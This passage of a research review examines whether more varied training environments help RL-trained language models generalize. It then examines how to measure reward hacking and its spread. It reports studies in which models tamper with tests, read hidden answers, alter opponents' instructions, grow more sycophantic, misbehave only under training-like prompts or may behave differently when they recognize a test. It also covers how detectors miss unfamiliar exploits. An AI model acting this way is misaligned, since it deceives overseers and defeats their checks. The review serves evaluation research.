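| 256 | 240 more |

The paper trains the same four models on each set. Qwen2.5-7B-Base and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, though R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned by imitation. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already gone through reinforcement learning. All four models consistently reached higher accuracy on the held-out environments when trained on larger sets. The paper presents these results as training curves with no table of scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

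This is good evidence against the idea that the amount of practice is all that matters. Every training step used 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, whatever the size of the set. In 400 steps, a model with one environment would practice about 51,200 multiplication problems, while a model with 256 environments would get about 200 problems from each. The second model did better on new environments despite having far less practice in any one of them. (Equal steps don't guarantee equal compute, because the trainer discards problems on which every attempt earns the same reward and generates more to replace them.)

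The evidence about the number of environments is weaker, because there is only one set of environments at each size. The agreement among the four models is reassuring, but they all trained on the same four sets, so we can't tell whether a different set of 16 environments would have done as well. The models also aren't fully independent, since ProRL-1.5B-v2 started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

The sets differ in subject as well as size. Three of the first four environments are about arithmetic, and only the next twelve include graphs and logic. An improvement between 4 and 16 environments could come from having more environments or from covering more subjects. Comparing training on 16 arithmetic environments with training on 16 mixed ones would help separate these effects.

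### Close relatives on both sides of the split

A random split of one suite can put very similar environments in training and test. Judging by their names, several of the held-out environments have a close relative in the largest training set:

| Held-out environment | Training environment |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
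| SubsetSumSequence | SubsetSum |
| StoneIntervalsGame | StoneGame |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |

The training environments in this table are all absent from the set of 16 and first appear in the set of 256, so the largest set has an advantage that may have little to do with general reasoning. Problems with similar names may need different methods, but practice on one Countdown puzzle probably helps at least a little with the other.

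To estimate how this advantage grows, suppose a held-out environment has exactly one close relative among the 350 others, and the developer draws the training set at random. The chance that a set of $k$ environments includes the relative is $k/350$, or 0.3% for one environment, 1.1% for four, 4.6% for 16 and 73% for 256. Held-out accuracy would then rise with the size of the set even if agents could transfer skills only between close relatives.

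The split still fairly tests how well a model performs on another environment from the same suite. To support a broader claim, the researchers could report accuracy separately for held-out environments with and without a close relative in training. If the gains are similar in both groups, relatives probably aren't the main reason for the curve. The environments also share authors and a common style of prompt and answer, which could explain the gains too, and only a test on environments from outside the suite can rule that out.

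### Six outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues also tested on six benchmarks from other teams, four in mathematics, one in coding and one in logical reasoning. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Further training on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

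The gain strongly supports the suite as a whole. The researchers didn't design the environments to resemble the benchmarks, so the gain is hard to attribute to a few environments that closely match the benchmark tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments. The model had already trained on the original dataset until it stopped improving, while the 400 environments gave it new problems with adaptive difficulty. The researchers also got the model that continued training on the original dataset from its developers, instead of training it themselves with matching settings. Any of these differences could account for part of the 2.88-point gap.

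In a second, better-matched comparison, the researchers trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Both runs used the same training setup and number of steps. The 400 environments gave an average score about two points higher, with better results in coding, logical reasoning and most of the mathematics benchmarks. This fits the view that variety helps, but adaptive difficulty could still explain some of the gain. Training on 16 environments with the same adaptive method, then testing on the same six benchmarks, would show more directly whether the number of environments matters.

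It is also uncertain how far these results apply to agents. In *RLVE*, the model reads a problem and writes one answer. It can't run code or call a tool, and it gets no observations. The problems therefore can't differ in hidden state, reversibility of actions or tool format. A set of 256 reasoning problems can vary widely in mathematics but not at all in many of the features that matter for a service desk.

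### Equal-sized mixtures of agent tasks

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran a smaller comparison on multi-turn tasks. They kept the number of training tasks fixed and varied the number of task types. In ALFWorld, the household simulator, each mixture had 1,000 tasks. The model first learned to imitate 300 examples, because it couldn't solve any of the tasks without them. The table shows success rates in percent, and the starting scores are calculated from the gains printed in the paper.

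| Reinforcement learning on | Pick-and-place test | Test on all six types |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 44 | 47 |
| 1,000 pick-and-place tasks | 63 | 59 |
| 250 tasks from each of four other types | 82 | 80 |
| 1,000 tasks drawn from all six types | 76 | 74 |

The agent trained on four task types scored 19 points higher than the specialist on the specialist's own type, pure pick-and-place, although the four types didn't include it. With 100 test episodes, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point gap between training on four types and training on six has a standard error of about six points, so it isn't good evidence that adding the last two types did harm.

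The specialist may have done poorly because its simpler tasks were less useful for training, rather than because they lacked variety. A typical heating task is to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, so an agent that practices heating also practices finding, picking up and placing objects, along with something harder. Training on 1,000 heating tasks alone would show whether the mixture helped or the simpler tasks were less useful. The paper also lists the four types inconsistently, as heat, cool, cook and examine in one place and clean, heat, cool and cook in another.

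Wang and Ammanabrolu did the same with SWE-Gym, training a specialist agent on 90 repair tasks from one project, getmoto, and a mixed agent on 18 tasks from each of five projects. Across all five projects, the mixed agent scored 22% and the specialist 11%, based on the share of software tests that passed. This comparison favors the mixed agent, which had trained on every project in the test. The getmoto results are more informative because the specialist had trained on five times as many tasks from that project. The mixed agent still scored higher there, 37% to 28%. With only 25 test tasks, however, differences of ten points could easily be chance.

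A third experiment, in a text adventure called TextWorld, had the opposite result. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 games with many objects, on 5,000 with many rooms, or on 2,500 of each. The table shows success on two kinds of game that were in none of the three training sets.

| Training games | 8 rooms, 12 objects, 4-step quest | 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8-step quest |
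|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Many objects | 27 | 13 |
| Many rooms | 51 | 21 |
| Half of each | 34 | 17 |

The mixture did better than the object games and worse than the room games in both tests. Variety seems to have worked as a hedge. A developer who doesn't know which games are most useful can mix them to avoid the worst choice, but gives up half of the practice on the best one. Comparing the mixture only with the object games would have made variety look clearly helpful.

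All three experiments vary tasks or settings within one environment or benchmark, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding new sets of rules. They also use only one mixture of each size, so they don't measure how much the choice of task types matters.

### Four kinds of coding problem

Sancaktar and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget of 20,000 problems is better spent on one environment or on four. All four involve short programs:

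- In induction, the model writes a program that fits a description and some examples.
- In abduction, it finds an input that would produce a given output.
- In deduction, it predicts the output for a given input.
- In fuzzing, it finds a valid input that makes a test of the program fail.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. They tested both on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and on two mathematics benchmarks, and reported the scores as curves. The four-environment model did better in mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, it was slightly behind when each model had one attempt at a problem (pass@1) but ahead when a success in any of ten attempts counted (pass@10). It also avoided a pattern seen in the induction-only model, which kept improving on easy coding problems while getting worse on medium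 ones.

This result is fairly well controlled, because the number of problems stayed the same and the mathematics tests came from outside the training domain. The main gap is that only induction had its own single-environment run. Deduction requires the model to work through a calculation step by step, which could help with mathematics by itself. If 20,000 deduction problems gave the same gain, the result would show that deduction is useful rather than that four environments are better than one. The two sets could also differ in their mix of easy and hard problems, and the same researchers found that difficulty affects what the model learns.

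Comparisons with real problems are harder to interpret. The researchers report that training on 20,000 generated problems from the four environments also gave better results than training on 25,000 real contest problems, on the mathematics benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench pass@10, for both Qwen and Llama3.1-8B Instruct. The Llama experiment had no run with induction alone, so its result could come from using generated problems, from their difficulty or from having four environments.

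### Model size, domain and distance

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *RLVE* found that variety helped at both 1.5 and 7 billion, but those models also differed in earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show how the benefit changes with size. A 30-billion-parameter model also gained from variety in the harness experiments by Bai and colleagues. A much larger model may already have most of the skills that 256 small puzzles teach, and so could gain less from them.

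How far the test tasks are from the training tasks explains more of the pattern. In the coding study, specialized training helped slightly on single attempts at familiar tasks, while varied training helped on mathematics. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found something similar in agents trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. It compared training on AppWorld, a narrow set of tasks, with training on the broader Terminal-Bench distribution, using about 20,000 turns of data for each. The narrow training did better with one attempt, but the broad training led by 69.0% to 65.8% with ten. The paper suggests that narrow training reduces the range of solutions an agent tries. The three-point gap is small, but the coding study found the same reversal.

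Agents may not need varied training to do well on a test that closely resembles their training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents to answer questions about one invented world, then tested them on other invented worlds with different facts. In new worlds of the same size, the agents scored as well as they had in the training world at every level of question difficulty. This is good evidence that they learned to search instead of memorizing the facts. But the new worlds required the same kind of search, so a developer who used them to compare training on one world with training on a hundred would probably find no benefit from the extra 99. Training on the hundred worlds might still help agents use a search tool that behaves differently.

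The effect of domain is harder to isolate from other differences between the studies. The reasoning and coding studies tested on outside benchmarks, while the household and text-adventure experiments stayed within one simulator. A larger benefit in one domain could therefore reflect the choice of test rather than the domain itself.

### The claim of a scaling law

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models of text environments, Li and colleagues conclude that adding environments gives "log-linear gains" that "saturate quickly without diversity". Log-linear means that the score follows

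$$\text{score} = a + b\log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of environments, so each doubling adds $b$ points. The claim has two parts, and the evidence the survey cites supports them unevenly.

| Work cited | What the survey credits it with |
|---|---|
| daVinci-Env | Log-linear gains in software repair, with over 45,000 environments from over 10,000 repositories |
| *RLVE* | A scaling law in the number of environments |
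| *EnvScaler* | Steady gains as the number of environments grows |
| *Agent World Model* | Better results after training with over 1,000 environments |
| AutoEnv | A widening gap between the best fixed learning strategy and one adapted to each environment |
| Game-RL | Better generalization in visual reasoning with more varied games |

In this list, only daVinci-Env reports a log-linear result. Steady gains are a weaker finding, because a curve can keep rising while it flattens out. Software repair is a special case because adding repositories brings new tasks and new code along with new environments, so a rising score could reflect more data, more variety or a larger number of environments.

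The term "scaling law" is too strong for the results in *RLVE*. The paper reports that larger training sets did better, but it compares only four sizes, with one set at each, and fits no equation. If the improvement were log-linear, going from 16 to 256 environments would help twice as much as going from 4 to 16, because it covers four doublings instead of two. If transfer between close relatives caused the whole effect, going from 16 to 256 would help 20 times as much, because it adds 240 environments instead of 12. Anyone who fits a law to such data should therefore remove the close relatives first.

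Testing the second part of the claim, about saturation, requires an experiment that increases the number of environments while keeping their variety low. Going by the survey's descriptions, none of the six works seems to do this. In the AutoEnv work, Zhang and colleagues compared learning methods rather than training sets.

Other studies give the idea some support. In the *DIVE* experiments by Chen and colleagues, gains leveled off sooner when new toolsets came only from finance. Sancaktar and colleagues found that increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 gave little further improvement. Adding 20,000 generated problems to the original 25,000 gave better results than using the 81,000 real ones on most coding measures. These results suggest that adding similar training material has diminishing returns, but they concern toolsets and problems, and adding environments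 could have a different effect.

A direct test could compare training on 4, 16 and 64 environments from one narrow family, such as graph problems, with training on the same numbers drawn from a whole suite. Eight random draws at each size from each source would require 48 training runs. Zeng and colleagues report 350 to 1,500 GPU-hours for each of their runs, so at that rate the test would take 16,800 to 72,000 GPU-hours for a single small model. The amount of compute needed is probably one reason researchers often report only one draw at each size.

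## Testing whether proxy behavior falls outside training

The comparisons of training sets so far measured task success, which can rise while an agent keeps pursuing a proxy. Suppose a test has 1,000 service-desk tasks, and the right order comes first in the list in 980 of them. An agent that always picks the first order scores 98%. Training on a more varied set could remove this habit completely and still raise the score by at most two points.

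To find out whether the proxy behavior is gone, a developer needs tasks where the proxy and the goal call for different actions, as in CoinRun after the researchers moved the coin. The developer also needs a way to detect which of the two the agent followed, and the same model's rate of proxy behavior before training as a baseline. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with added reinforcement learning. It reports substantially more cheating by R1-Zero on identical tool-use tasks. Without V3's rate for comparison, R1-Zero's rate would not be evidence that reinforcement learning had contributed.

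### Faulty verifiers and wrong goals

Exploiting a faulty verifier and pursuing the wrong goal when the verifier is correct need different tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, calls the first specification gaming (many papers call it reward hacking) and the second goal misgeneralization.

Suppose a customer at the retail desk wants to cancel an order and get a refund, but the verifier checks only the order's `status` field. An agent that changes the field without issuing the refund earns full reward. More tasks with the same verifier would not expose this behavior, so the developer needs a second, stricter score that is not used in training.

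If the correct order was always first in training, the developer has to shuffle the list to expose an agent that always picks the first order. The ordinary verifier is then good enough, while a stricter score without shuffling would not expose the agent. A low score could also come from confusion, so the developer should log which order the agent chose. Picking the first order in nearly every failed task suggests that the agent is following a rule, while scattered errors suggest incompetence.

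Situations that separate a goal from a proxy can be hard to think of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method in which an adversary searches for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If an agent heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. A tester could use the same kind of search.

The two failures can also occur together. An agent that earned reward by fooling one verifier might learn to satisfy whatever check it can see, and pursue that goal in environments with other verifiers.

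### Cheating that spreads from an arithmetic game

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of spread. A model has to combine a given set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with the puzzle and its answer and one with the test that checks the answer. It can therefore earn reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with a file. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, checks the answer against the original puzzle. An attempt counts as cheating if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, so measuring the cheating rate takes no human judgment.

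The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. The fine-tuning data included every solution that passed its own test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated.

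The two models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always tampered with the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always altered the puzzle. A detector that checked only the test file would have reported no cheating by the 3B model, although it cheated on about 60% of puzzles.

To measure how far the cheating spread, Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. Each problem had up to three visible tests and additional hidden ones. On HumanEval, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On the LeetCode problems, three trained models had cheating rates between 10% and 14%.

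These rates are less exact than those for the puzzles. A language model, GPT-5-nano, labeled the cheats, and its agreement with human labelers ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81. It looked for answers written to fit the visible tests, so the rates may leave out other exploits. The rates are also shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so a model too weak to pass any doesn't get a low cheating rate. However, the share can rise without any more cheating. If a model passes 80 problems and cheats on four of them, its rate is 5%. If it later passes only 20 and still cheats on four, its rate is 20%. Also reporting cheats as a share of all problems would show whether this had happened.

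The outside tests also used the same two-file format as training, and the HumanEval prompt included the same statement that reward depends on the test passing. The untrained models saw that prompt too, so the prompt alone can't explain the rise, but the trained models may have cheated partly because the format was familiar. Shared structure usually makes an agent look better than it is, but here it could make cheating look more general than it is. Running the same problems in an ordinary coding harness would help show how much the cheating depends on the format.

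Khalifa and colleagues also tried to reduce the cheating. Penalizing detected cheats during training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This is good evidence that a reduction can carry over to other tasks, though 15% is still five times the untrained model's rate on HumanEval. A strict prompt that forbade tampering also suppressed cheating on the puzzles, but the model's true reward fell to zero, which means it had stopped solving them too. Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning examples worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method.

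### Planted exploits in text games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built environments from 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, and planted exploits whose use a program could detect. They gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game. Depending on the game, the agent might find the hidden answer, a bug in the rules, or its opponent's instructions, which it could read or alter. Each model played five sequences of three games in every environment, and a sequence counted as a hack if the agent used an exploit at least once. The table shows hack rates in percent for four of the twelve models.

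| Model | Hidden answer | Planted bug | Reading instructions | Altering instructions | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Mean of all twelve | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

A model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini used the planted bugs least often of any model but altered its opponent's instructions far more often than any other. The rates of zero are also uncertain. Nearly all the rates in the two-player games are multiples of 1/35, so most probably come from 35 sequences, and zero hacks in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

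In separate experiments, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. This complicates any comparison of an agent before and after training, because an agent that improves at the games will find them easier and may hack less for that reason alone. It could start hacking again on harder tasks. The developer can check for this by also comparing the two versions of the agent on tasks that each solves equally often.

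Prompts that explicitly forbade hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models tested, but not to zero, and threatening the model with replacement made little difference. Memory had a larger effect than these prompts. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the hidden answer, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A test with one short game per attempt could therefore miss hacking that appears in longer use.

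The program counts opening the hidden answer as a hack, but this action isn't always evidence of a goal. The instructions don't forbid reading other files, and an agent might open one out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues argue that repeated use and reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them point to deliberate exploitation in at least some cases.

The researchers only evaluated existing models, so their results don't show whether training can reduce hacking. They suggest using such environments in training, but this would create a new form of shared structure between training and testing. An agent could learn to avoid exploits in one simulated file system and still use them elsewhere, so the test would need exploits of a different design from those in training.

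### Observed and hidden rewards in grid worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017, for language models. In five of them, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers intended. In Boat Race, for example, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can collect observed reward without finishing one. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden reward, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

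The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all the models scored close to the minimum and showed no comparable gap between the rewards, so the later gap came from training. The table gives approximate scores after training. (The 7B result for Absent Supervisor describes two of three runs, and the 14B runs stopped before they had fully converged.)

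| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | 40 | 25 |

Boat Race allows a hidden score near 50, so a score near zero means the models had learned almost nothing of the intended task. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model did better on both measures. Çağatan and Zhao describe its gap as narrower, but in these rounded figures the gap is 15 points for both model sizes.

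They attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models found a rewarding strategy almost at once and never tried the safe one, so GRPO had no successful safe attempts to reinforce. Assigning credit to individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and giving the models a longer history all failed to solve the problem.

A good hidden score can be misleading. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists interruption, the untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about as high as possible, but its reasoning showed that it had walked onto the interruption tile deliberately because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. A low score can also come from misunderstanding the environment. In Island Navigation, where the two rewards are identical, small models learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal.

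### Reductions that don't carry over

A reduction measured on one exploit may not apply to others. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. With no countermeasure, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of problems by the end of training. Wu and Tang then used the model's internal activations to score how strongly each attempt was associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward for high-scoring attempts, which lowered cheating to 24.9%. The model's honest success rate, measured without access to the tests, rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that could not cheat during training.

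This is a large improvement, and measuring honest success separately makes it more convincing. But the cheating test used the same exploit as training, so the fall to 24.9% is evidence only about that exploit. Wu and Tang also tested the model on two other coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, where it couldn't rewrite the tests, so those results measure only coding ability.

Results also depend on when the behavior is measured. Without a countermeasure, the models first tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed, then attempted honest solutions from about step 10 to step 25, and then returned to cheating with more success. A developer who measured only at step 20 might have concluded that the cheating was disappearing. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly instead of returning to cheating, which fits the finding by Roth and colleagues about difficulty.

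Detectors of reward hacking may transfer to new tasks less well than the hacking itself. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, from 36.2% to 58.7%. But detectors transferred to or from coding had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad attempt above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors transferred better between sycophancy and a bias toward long answers, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77.

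*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem. In 35 scripted episodes of one synthetic task, a fixed rule combined with a capable language model caught every known exploit and raised one false alarm, but both the rule and the model missed an unfamiliar exploit. The model had usually described the suspicious action correctly, so it seems not to have recognized the action as cheating.

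Exploits seem harder to detect in agentic tasks than in single responses. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) compared six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best was about 93% accurate. The four strongest models tested on all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use, and the share of exploits they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, task and type of exploit, so tool use may not be the cause. Detectors can still learn something general, since fine-tuning one on the other datasets improved its AUC on five of six held-out datasets.

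Misbehavior can also disappear from ordinary tests while remaining in situations that resemble training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers to the same questions as a Python string. Code-related prompts could also bring out some misalignment in models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior.

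A test that closely resembles training can overstate an agent's skill. For example, tests that supply BabyAI's action lists wouldn't reveal that an agent depends on them. But when testing for misbehavior, a test that looks nothing like training can understate the risk. A developer therefore needs to give the agent opportunities to misbehave both in settings that resemble the training environments and in settings that don't. An agent that learned to cheat with software tools should be tested with software tools, because good answers to chat questions wouldn't show that it had stopped cheating.

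The same concern applies to inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that an exploit is acceptable and removes that statement afterwards. In *Countdown-Code*, this nearly eliminated cheating once the statement was removed. However, Dubiński and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that prompts resembling the statement could bring misbehavior back, even when they were harmless or meant the opposite. The developer should therefore test both without the statement and with prompts that resemble it.

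*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained students to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. The students learned the training tasks about equally well from both, but safe behavior was considerably harder to generalize to new tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gains from safety training persisted after later training for helpfulness. That result concerns further training, so an agent's safe behavior could last in familiar tasks and still fail in new ones.

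An agent might also behave well because it recognizes a test. The original grid worlds had been public for years, so Çağatan and Zhao withheld the objective and gave the models only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. This makes recognition less likely, but an agent can then fail simply because it doesn't know the objective. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without being told, so missing instructions don't fully explain the failure. A developer could test for recognition more directly by presenting the same opportunity to cheat in a well-known test and in a newly written, realistic setting. If the agent cheats less in the well-known test, it may have recognized it.

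### How the mix of opportunities changes the result

Suppose an agent at the service desks initially uses each of two exploits in 30% of opportunities. The developer trains against one of them, and its rate falls to 3%. The other never came up in training, and its rate falls only to 24%. If a share $f$ of the test's opportunities involve the familiar exploit, the overall rate after training is

$$f \times 3\% + (1-f) \times 24\%$$

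| Familiar opportunities | Rate before | Rate after | Apparent reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 30% | 5.1% | 83% |
| 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 21.9% | 27% |

All three rows describe the same agent. The first test is probably the easiest to build, because the developer already has many examples of the exploit from training. Nearly half of the remaining hacks in that test come from the 10% of opportunities that were unfamiliar.

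A detector tuned on the familiar exploit would hide even more. If it catches 95% of familiar hacks and 25% of unfamiliar ones, with no false alarms, the measured hack rate in the test with an even mix would fall from 18% to 4.4%, while the true rate falls from 30% to 13.5%.

False alarms matter most when hacks are rare. In the study by Quan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses. At that rate, over 40% of the flags for the familiar exploit would be mistakes after training. The developer can correct for both kinds of error with

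$$r = \frac{q - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

where $r$ is the estimated hack rate, $q$ is the share of attempts flagged, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $s$ is the share of hacks the detector catches. The correction works only if the developer measures $s$ separately for each exploit, preferably by having people read a random sample of attempts that includes unflagged ones.

### What to report

A single rate can't convey any of this, so developers should report each exploit separately. If the invented test has 1,000 opportunities and 90% are familiar, the report might include:

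| | Familiar exploit | Unfamiliar exploit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opportunities | 900 | 100 |
| Rate before training | 30% | 30% |
| Rate after training | 3% | 24% |
| Standard error after training (points) | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Hacks the detector catches | 95% | 25% |

These standard errors assume independent opportunities and don't include detector error. Even without these added sources of uncertainty, 100 opportunities are too few to tell whether the unfamiliar rate fell at all. Detecting a fall from 30% to 24% with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 850 opportunities before training and 850 after, and more if many of them come from the same environment.

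Developers may undercount an agent's opportunities to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that agents repairing software sometimes obtained a published fix instead of working one out from the bug report. Later checks found many exploit paths that the developers hadn't observed during training and that their cleanup procedures didn't cover. It helps to describe how the team looked for exploits and to list separately any that it found only after the test.

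The same report should include task success, measured where the agent has no known way to cheat. Otherwise, an agent that stopped attempting the tasks, as happened under the strict prompt in *Countdown-Code*, could look like a success.

### The missing experiment

A brief literature search found no study that varies only environment diversity and measures proxy behavior on independently built tests, though one may exist. Sancaktar and colleagues came close to isolating diversity in training by comparing one coding environment with four while keeping the number of problems the same, but their reported results are about task success.

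The result of such a study is hard to predict. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, training a model to exploit rewards in three domains had a stronger effect than training it in any single one, while a countermeasure trained on all three worked almost as well as separate versions for each. More varied environments might therefore make cheating generalize more widely if many of them have faulty verifiers, and make honest behavior generalize more widely if few do.

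A direct test could train one group of agents on tasks from a single authoring pipeline and another on the same number of tasks from several pipelines. Both sets would have the same share of tasks with a faulty verifier. Otherwise, a set collected from many teams could contain more faulty verifiers than a set from one careful team, and the difference in cheating could come from the faults rather than the variety. A separate team that hadn't seen the training exploits would then build the opportunities to cheat in the test.
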